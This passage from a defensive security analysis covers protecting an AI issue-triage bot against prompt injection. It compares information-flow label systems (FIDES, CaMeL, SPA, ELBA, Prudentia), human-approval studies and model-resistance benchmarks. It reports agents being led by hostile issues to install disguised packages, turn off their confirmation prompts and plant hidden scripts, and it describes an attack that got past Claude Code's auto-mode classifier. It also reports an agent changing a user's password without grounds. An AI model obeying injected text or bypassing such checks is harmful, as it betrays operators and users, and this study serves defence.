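If a path breaks a rule, the software returns that path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The rule about tickets also helps against injections, because a hostile alert couldn't make the program drop the ticket silently, though it could still get the ticket resolved as a false alarm.

### The label rules in FIDES

CaMeL's policies can express almost anything, but each one is only as good as the person who wrote it. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses more uniform rules. It gives each piece of data a secrecy label (public or secret) and a trust label (trusted or untrusted). When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. This operation is called a join and has the symbol ⊔:

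(public, untrusted) ⊔ (secret, trusted) = (secret, untrusted)

In the basic version, the label of the model's context is the join of the labels of everything the model has read:

label(context) = label(text₁) ⊔ label(text₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(textₙ)

Whatever the model writes next gets the same label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it.

A secrecy label can also list the people allowed to read something. The join of two such labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

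Before each tool call, ordinary code can apply two rules:

1. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the label of the call, joined with the labels of its arguments, is trusted.
2. A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

These rules closely resemble Biba's and Bell and LaPadula's rules from the 1970s. The operator decides which of these rules each tool must satisfy. The second rule alone doesn't stop an injection from triggering a call, but it limits who can receive the data.

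### The issue bot with a single model

Suppose one model does all the work in the running example, and a stranger opens a public issue.

| What the bot does | Label of the context afterwards, or result |
|---|---|
| Starts with the operator's instructions | (public, trusted) |
| Reads the new issue | (public, untrusted) |
| Searches the other public issues | (public, untrusted) |
| Opens a private file | (secret, untrusted) |
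| Tries to edit the code | The first rule blocks it, because the context is untrusted |
| Tries to comment on the public issue | The second rule blocks it, because the public may not read the private file |
| Tries to apply a public label | Both rules block it, unless the operator has made an exception |

The second rule would block even a comment that only thanked the reporter, since the model wrote the comment after reading the file.

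The operator can make an exception for labels because ordinary code can check them. The exception would only allow a bot with an untrusted, secret context to apply one of the eight permitted labels to the current issue. Each label could reveal up to 3 bits about the private file. If that is too much, the operator can have the bot apply the label before it opens the file. The context is still public at that point, so the label can't reveal anything private.

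### The same bot with a quarantined model

The single-model bot loses its ability to comment as soon as it opens the private file. FIDES avoids this by using variables, as in the dual-model pattern. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the context keeps its old label. Less sensitive parts of the result stay visible, so the model might see an email's date but not its text.

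The planning model can then ask a quarantined model a question about the variable and specify the type of answer it must give. FIDES adds this type to the answer's label and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries less than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. A policy can therefore accept a yes or no derived from untrusted text where it would refuse free text.

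Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that checks three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, adds the meeting to the calendar. The planning model sees only a yes or no answer. It is still acting on untrusted data, but the researchers accept this because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection.

The issue bot could work in the same way. Its steps never change, so ordinary code can do the planning:

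1. Code fetches the issue and labels it (public, untrusted).
2. A quarantined model reads the issue and picks one of eight labels, which code applies.
3. The same model picks one of 20 components, and code opens the private file for that component.
4. A second quarantined model reads the issue and the private file, and picks one of four replies: the next release fixes this, the team knows about it but has no fix yet, the team needs more information, or a person will look into it.
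5. Code posts the stock text for that reply, under an exception that lets a choice among four become public.

The model that picked the label never saw private code, so the label reveals none of it. The reply can reveal at most 2 bits of information about that code per issue. The issue's text can influence the label, the component and the reply, any of which may be wrong, but the text can't cause any other action.

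The price is that the bot can no longer explain itself. Some legitimate answers survive and others don't:

| What the reporter wants to know | Can the bot still answer in public? |
|---|---|
| Whether the next release fixes the bug | Yes, with a stock reply |
| Which public file contains the fault | Yes, if a separate model that has never seen private code writes the comment |
| Which setting avoids the crash, when only the private code shows it | No, unless somebody wrote that reply in advance |
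| What to do about two unrelated faults in one report | Only in part, because the bot picks one reply |
| What caused a fault that lies several private files away | No, because the bot opens only one file |

The bot can no longer give reporters its most specific answers, which are often the ones they need most. It can still put those answers in a note for staff, who are allowed to read the private code. If a project's code is mostly public, few answers would depend on step 4.

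Costa and colleagues offer a way to predict which jobs these limits impair most. They call a task data-independent if the same tool calls would complete it whatever the data contained, though some of these tasks also need a quarantined model to process text. In a data-dependent task, the planning model must see some of the data before choosing the next call. Four of the issue bot's five jobs are data-independent: labelling, setting a priority, asking for details, and finding duplicates from a shortlist. Tracing a fault through code is data-dependent, because each file determines which one to open next.

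### What the separation costs

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the chat application Slack. It also plants injections in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent that has no variables, both running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

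| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without label checks and 42% with them. Adding variables raised the average to 50%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either agent after the researchers corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand.

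Some of the tasks were lost because GPT-4o, an older model, often mixed up variable names or made calls that unnecessarily lowered the context's trust. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

A better model can't recover the rest, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the checks exist to prevent. Bug reports create the same conflict when they list steps for reproducing a fault. A bot that follows those steps is carrying out a stranger's instructions, so it still needs the disposable machine described earlier, regardless of its labels.

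Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. But when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, turning on its policy checks halved the number it completed. Their own agent, with checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without them, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement, since about 44% of the banking tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

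Two systems from 2026 were tested on newer models. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes a complete plan, checks every flow of information in it, and refuses to run the plan if it breaks a rule. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, in which the model writes programs in Haskell, whose type system can reject a forbidden action before the program runs. ELBA controls information flow with an existing Haskell library that checks labels as the program runs.

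| System and test | Model | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with them | Successful attacks without label checks | Successful attacks with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA on AgentDojo | GPT-5.4-nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SPA on AgentDojo tasks split into several requests | GPT-5.4-nano | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with forced injections | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 5 | 67–76% | 40–48% | 16–42% | 0% |

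The completion rates for SPA are from runs without attacks, and those for ELBA are from runs under attack.

The first row weakens the case for labels. SPA's fixed plans already stopped all but four of 949 attacks, and adding label checks stopped those four but reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. About 53% of SPA's runs ended because a plan broke a rule, typically by passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. SPA never lets the model revise a rejected plan, since repeated attempts could turn the checker's replies into a channel for attackers. This makes SPA safer but also means it completes fewer tasks.

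AgentDojo's injections are now too weak to be much of a test. Zhou and colleagues found that all four of their models resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack setting without any label checks, in both ELBA and CaMeL. They then simulated a perfect injection by replacing the model's task with the attacker's text whenever that text reached the model. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded with them. Labels are therefore worth using mainly for an operator who expects stronger attacks than AgentDojo's.

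ELBA also completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. CaMeL has to write its program before it reads anything, while ELBA can read some data and then write more code. In ELBA, a model can keep its tools after reading untrusted text because the labels restrict what it can do with them. About 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, so this comparison favors ELBA.

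None of these tests measures triage. The closest is WASP, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in issues on a simulated GitLab (a code-hosting site like GitHub) and in posts on a simulated Reddit. But the agent's legitimate task is only to post a comment or upvote a post, which it can do without reading the text of the issue or post.

### Labels that only get stricter

Under the basic rules, a context can become more secret or less trusted but never the reverse, so a single unnecessary lookup can block the rest of the agent's work. In one Slack task, GPT-4o listed all the channels although the request already named the right one. The list contained untrusted text, so the agent lost permission to finish.

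The simplest remedy for a triage bot is to start a new context for every item. Within an item, FIDES's variables keep untrusted text out of the main context. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that finds which parts of the context influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from only those parts, often with a less strict label. Girrens and Wang suggest setting different trust requirements for different arguments of a tool, so that a comment's text could be untrusted while the issue number had to be trusted.

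If a bot keeps notes between sessions, it must keep their labels too. SPA stores each result with its original label, and the planning model later sees only a description of the result. A false note that a stranger planted in the bot's memory would therefore stay untrusted, and the bot couldn't use it to close someone else's report if the operator required trusted data for that.

The agent can also ask a person for permission when a rule blocks it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies overstate how much labels reduce an agent's usefulness because they ignore these requests. Commercial agents often need approval for every action with serious consequences, while an agent with labels needs it only for actions that break a rule. A fair comparison would count how many tasks each agent completes with at most k approvals.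 Earlier studies allowed protected agents no approvals (k = 0) but let unprotected ones act without limit.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. It gives the planning model the label on its context and the rules each tool must satisfy, and it requires the model to give a reason before opening a variable. The table shows results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The approval counts include only tasks the agent completed.

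| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Labels and variables accounted for most of the reduction in approvals, and better planning added only a little. Planning mattered more with o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab tests.

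Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But the person then vouches for the whole email, including anything they overlooked. The researchers chose not to offer this shortcut for secret data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate usually depends on the situation.

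Every request takes up a maintainer's time, so the operator of a triage bot would do better to plan the order of steps in advance, for example by having the bot apply public labels before it opens private files.

### What the guarantees leave out

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's planning loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means that any fixed sequence of steps must have the same effect on everything public in two runs that differ only in their secret data. The property doesn't cover timing or which steps the agent takes. For example, if the bot asks for more details only when the private code contains a certain function, anyone who sees the question learns that the function exists.

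Noninterference would cover the choice of steps, but the researchers consider it too restrictive. In practice it would forbid every publicly visible action after any step that might have read a secret. SPA does track these choices. When a plan contains a condition, SPA joins the condition's label to the label of every step that depends on it:

label(step) = label(condition) ⊔ label(inputs)

A public question that depended on private code would then count as secret, and SPA would reject the plan. This closes the gap but makes SPA reject more plans.

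CaMeL is also designed to track conditions but has no comparable proof. Besides the retry loop described earlier, Garby and colleagues found a leak in how CaMeL handles branches. CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter only if the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether the change happens, an unchanged variable can reveal the secret while its label remains public.

Proofs also depend on the labels being right. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is reasonable for testing whether the rules work, but it means no attack in the test could arrive through a field marked as trusted. A real operator has to guess which fields an attacker might use. Issue text is an obvious one, but branch names, file names and log entries are easier to miss.

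The rules also do not make an answer correct. When the researchers corrected AgentDojo's scores, they stopped counting attacks that changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Excluding these attacks may be fair for an office assistant, but in triage they produce a false verdict, which is often all the attacker wants.

An agent can also act badly without an attacker, even when it obeys every rule. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden in a variable that the agent never read. The agent decided the transaction was suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. The rules allowed the change because the agent had read nothing untrusted.

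Finally, these systems treat the initial request as trusted. FIDES labels the first message (public, trusted) unless the operator sets a different label. Cline's workflow copied the title of each issue into that message. If a bot built on FIDES did the same, the title would be labeled trusted even though a stranger wrote it, and the trust rule would let an injection in the title trigger any action. To avoid this, the operator has to keep the title out of the first message and have a tool fetch it, so that it arrives with an untrusted label.

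## How well human approval and resistant models catch what gets through

Even when a bot is restricted in what it can change, ordinary code can't judge some of its proposals, such as comments and file edits. Designers usually have a person or a second model review those, or trust the first model to resist prompt injection.

### An approval study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous actions. In auto mode, a model called a classifier checks each tool call, so the user isn't asked to approve each one. The classifier tries to block any call that is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic paid for the experiment and published it to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result.

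A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

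| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person reviewing everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

With this many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved as they would at work, since they had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The 89% is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would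 have blocked in the study.

Anthropic's usage data suggests real users aren't very careful either. They approve 97% of permission prompts, though most prompts are probably for harmless commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, so for many users the alternative to auto mode is no review.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop may also partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

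### A maintainer's queue of proposals

If the issue bot handles 10,000 issues a year and proposes a label, a priority and a comment for each, a maintainer who has to approve every proposal will read 30,000 of them, or about 115 every working day. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 167 hours a year. A maintainer who clears the day's queue in one sitting will pass the fiftieth proposal before the halfway point, and nearly all of the proposals will be harmless, as they were for the testers.

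Claude Code's users push back more on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot attacks, since a user may reject a plan simply because they would do the work differently. An operator can use this by letting code apply labels and priorities without approval, and asking maintainers to review only rare, consequential changes such as edits to files.

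Even then, the reviewer has to notice the attack. In the poisoned documentation change that Microsoft described, the hostile issue contained a request for a feature to collect diagnostic data and step-by-step instructions for the bot to find a particular heading, read the file, add an image in a block of HTML and open a pull request.

A maintainer who checked the proposal against the issue would have found that they matched, because the attacker wrote the issue to justify the change. The added image was invisible on the finished page, so previewing the page wouldn't have revealed it. A line-by-line view of the changes would normally show the HTML, but the maintainer would have to read it and recognise what it did. Ordinary code could help by flagging any proposal that adds active HTML to a documentation page.

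Approval requests can also include better information. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* recommends tying each request to the actual command, its destination, the files it affects and the source of the instruction. A maintainer who sees that a new script came from a stranger's issue has a reason to check it more carefully. Anthropic's experiment didn't test requests like this, so their effect is unknown.

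*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the "human weak link" as a design principle, along with least privilege and complete mediation. A secure design has to account for users approving requests they don't understand, administrators writing rules that are too permissive, and developers introducing bugs into the component that enforces the rules. People may also check less as they get used to agents. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, 2026), a study of security problems in agent-assisted software development, suggests that developers may be becoming less vigilant.

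### How well current models resist

Reviewers would have less to catch if models ignored injections. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether they do. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

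Most of the protection comes from the models' own resistance to attacks. With both auto mode and the permission prompts switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. We can therefore learn very little from this test about how much the classifier adds.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, where 5.83% of attacks succeeded when a second model reviewed its actions and 19.03% succeeded when the model had full access. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks were new to all the tested models, but nobody adapted them to those models.

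Developers' system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found, also show rapid improvement. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The browser figures for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic. That model's results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

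| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own indirect injections, average per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Anthropic's browser attacks, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Claude Opus 5: 3.70% |

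For OpenAI's models, the attack success rate fell about 18-fold on OpenAI's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to run its own test, so part of the larger improvement may be specific to that attacker's style. The two Gray Swan rows may not be comparable, since the developers could have used different sets of attacks.

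Indirect injections are the ones that matter for triage, because they arrive in material the model processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. That figure understates the risk from an issue filed by a stranger by a factor of about 75.

A more capable model isn't always more resistant. In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate was 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. Resistance also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in early 2026. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. An operator should therefore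 look for results on the exact model, in a setting similar to the bot's.

A model that resists injections can also make mistakes of its own. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even with a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of cases. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in normal use should be lower. Limits on what an agent can change protect against these errors as well as injections.

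### Malicious issues

The results are much worse in a test built from the kind of text a triage bot reads. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) gave malicious software issues to three coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop), and 66.5% of the attacks got past every safeguard.

The researchers started with six genuine issues from two Python projects and produced 696 malicious variants. Some had the harmful request in the issue itself, and others put it in a comment, a PDF or a linked website. Promptfoo counts 4,176 runs across six combinations of agent and model, of which 2,776 ended in an unsafe action. Vaughan, in an article also titled *IssueTrojanBench*, breaks the results down by type of attack:

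| What the issue got the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a disguised software package | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's settings so that it stops asking for confirmation | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that could run later | 59.8% |
| Use up the machine's resources | 24.9% |

Part of the gap between 66.5% and zero is due to the models. The study used GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all older than the Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test. Sonnet 4.6 did best, but attacks still succeeded in 41.1% of its runs.

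The type of harm probably matters more. Legitimate issues often include requests to install a package, so a malicious one looks like ordinary work. A request to send private data to an unknown address is easier to recognise as malicious. The attack on Cline's triage bot began with a package installation, and a model trained to refuse obvious theft might well have allowed it.

When an attack failed, the model had nearly always refused it. Vaughan reports that the software around the models didn't block any of the attacks, and that marking text as untrusted helped little. These results are for coding agents that can install packages and edit files. A bot that can only choose a label has no tool that could carry out any of the four attacks.

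The study's large number of runs is somewhat misleading, because all the variants came from six issues. Promptfoo warns against treating 66.5% as the rate for real issues or as a ranking of vendors. Counting refusals is also not enough, because a bot that refused every unusual issue would score perfectly but be useless. *CodeIPI*, another benchmark that hides injections in issues, code comments and README files, also measures whether the agent completes its legitimate task and detects the injection.

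### What zero successes in 720 attempts establishes

Zero observed successes don't imply a success rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 720 attempts is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.0042

A model with a true failure rate of 0.42% would therefore get a perfect score in one test out of 20. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't show that. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

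The calculation treats the 720 attempts as independent, but they were 10 repetitions of each of 72 scenarios. If a model always responds to a given scenario the same way, the test has only 72 independent results, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%. The most defensible bound is between this and the original bound.

At 10,000 issues a year, the bounds allow the following:

| | 720 independent attempts | 72 independent scenarios |
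|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the success rate | 0.42% | 4.1% |
| Expected successes if all 10,000 issues are hostile | 42 | about 410 |
| Expected successes if 100 issues are hostile | 0.4 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one success if 100 issues are hostile | 34% | 98% |

A hundred hostile issues would be 1% of the total, which is high for a typical project but possible for a popular one. These are the worst cases consistent with the test, not forecasts.

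Older results confirm that repeated attempts aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios, while in others one succeeds within a few attempts. The average success rate across scenarios therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can find the vulnerable ones.

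A success rate per attack understates the chance that an attacker who can try repeatedly will succeed at least once. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its new browser safeguards on, when an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. At that rate, 100 attempts produce 1.4 successes on average.

### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to new attacks that resemble those in the test, and a real attacker looks for attacks that don't. If the repository is public, the attacker can build a copy of the bot and try injections there until one works, as Khan and the documentation attacker both did. The operator never sees the failed attempts, and the first hostile issue to reach the real bot may already have a high chance of success. If it works, the attacker can use it again.

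Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack on auto mode. He got Claude Code to download an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it without the model detecting this (Willison, 2026). Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and issued a command to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

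This attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each step looked reasonable by itself, and the classifier judges actions one at a time. Repeating the 72 scenarios more times would have lowered the statistical bound without revealing this weakness.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always find a way around defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data, based on the history of attacks on image classifiers and earlier language models. The recent improvements don't refute this, because most of the published tests used fixed sets of attacks. A resistant model still makes the attacker work harder, and the paper acknowledges that robustness reduces the burden on other defences.

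### What failure rate is tolerable?

Willison considers even a defence that stops 99% of attacks inadequate, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%. In September 2025, he objected to an article in *The Economist* that compared building on language models to the way Victorian engineers allowed for unreliable iron by making structures stronger than necessary. He agreed with most of the comparison but thought it didn't suit security. The Victorians were allowing for weak material, not for an adversary searching for the joint most likely to fail.

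Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that auto mode is far safer than the average human reviewer for risks such as prompt injection and data theft. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar went further, suggesting the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but objects that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious package whose setup instructions look like a normal way to run a project's tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

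The two sides are partly answering different questions. Let n be the number of dangerous actions that reach a reviewer in a year, q the share the reviewer misses, and L the average loss from each one missed. The expected yearly loss is

n × q × L

If n and L are the same for both reviewers, the one with the lower q is better. Of 100 dangerous commands like those in the experiment, people would miss about 86 and auto mode about 11. This difference is a strong reason to replace routine approvals with an automated check.

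Whether 11 misses are acceptable depends on L. If each miss is a wrong label that takes 10 minutes to correct, correcting all 11 takes less than two hours. If one miss exposes a credential for publishing software, as at Cline, a single failure could affect every user. An adversary can also cause more misses by making more attempts and concentrating on the kind of attack that q underestimates. Restricting what the bot can change limits L even for attacks nobody has tested.

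Anthropic's formal position is more cautious than its staff's remarks. It recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating the attack as a breach of a security guarantee. It described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of network access.
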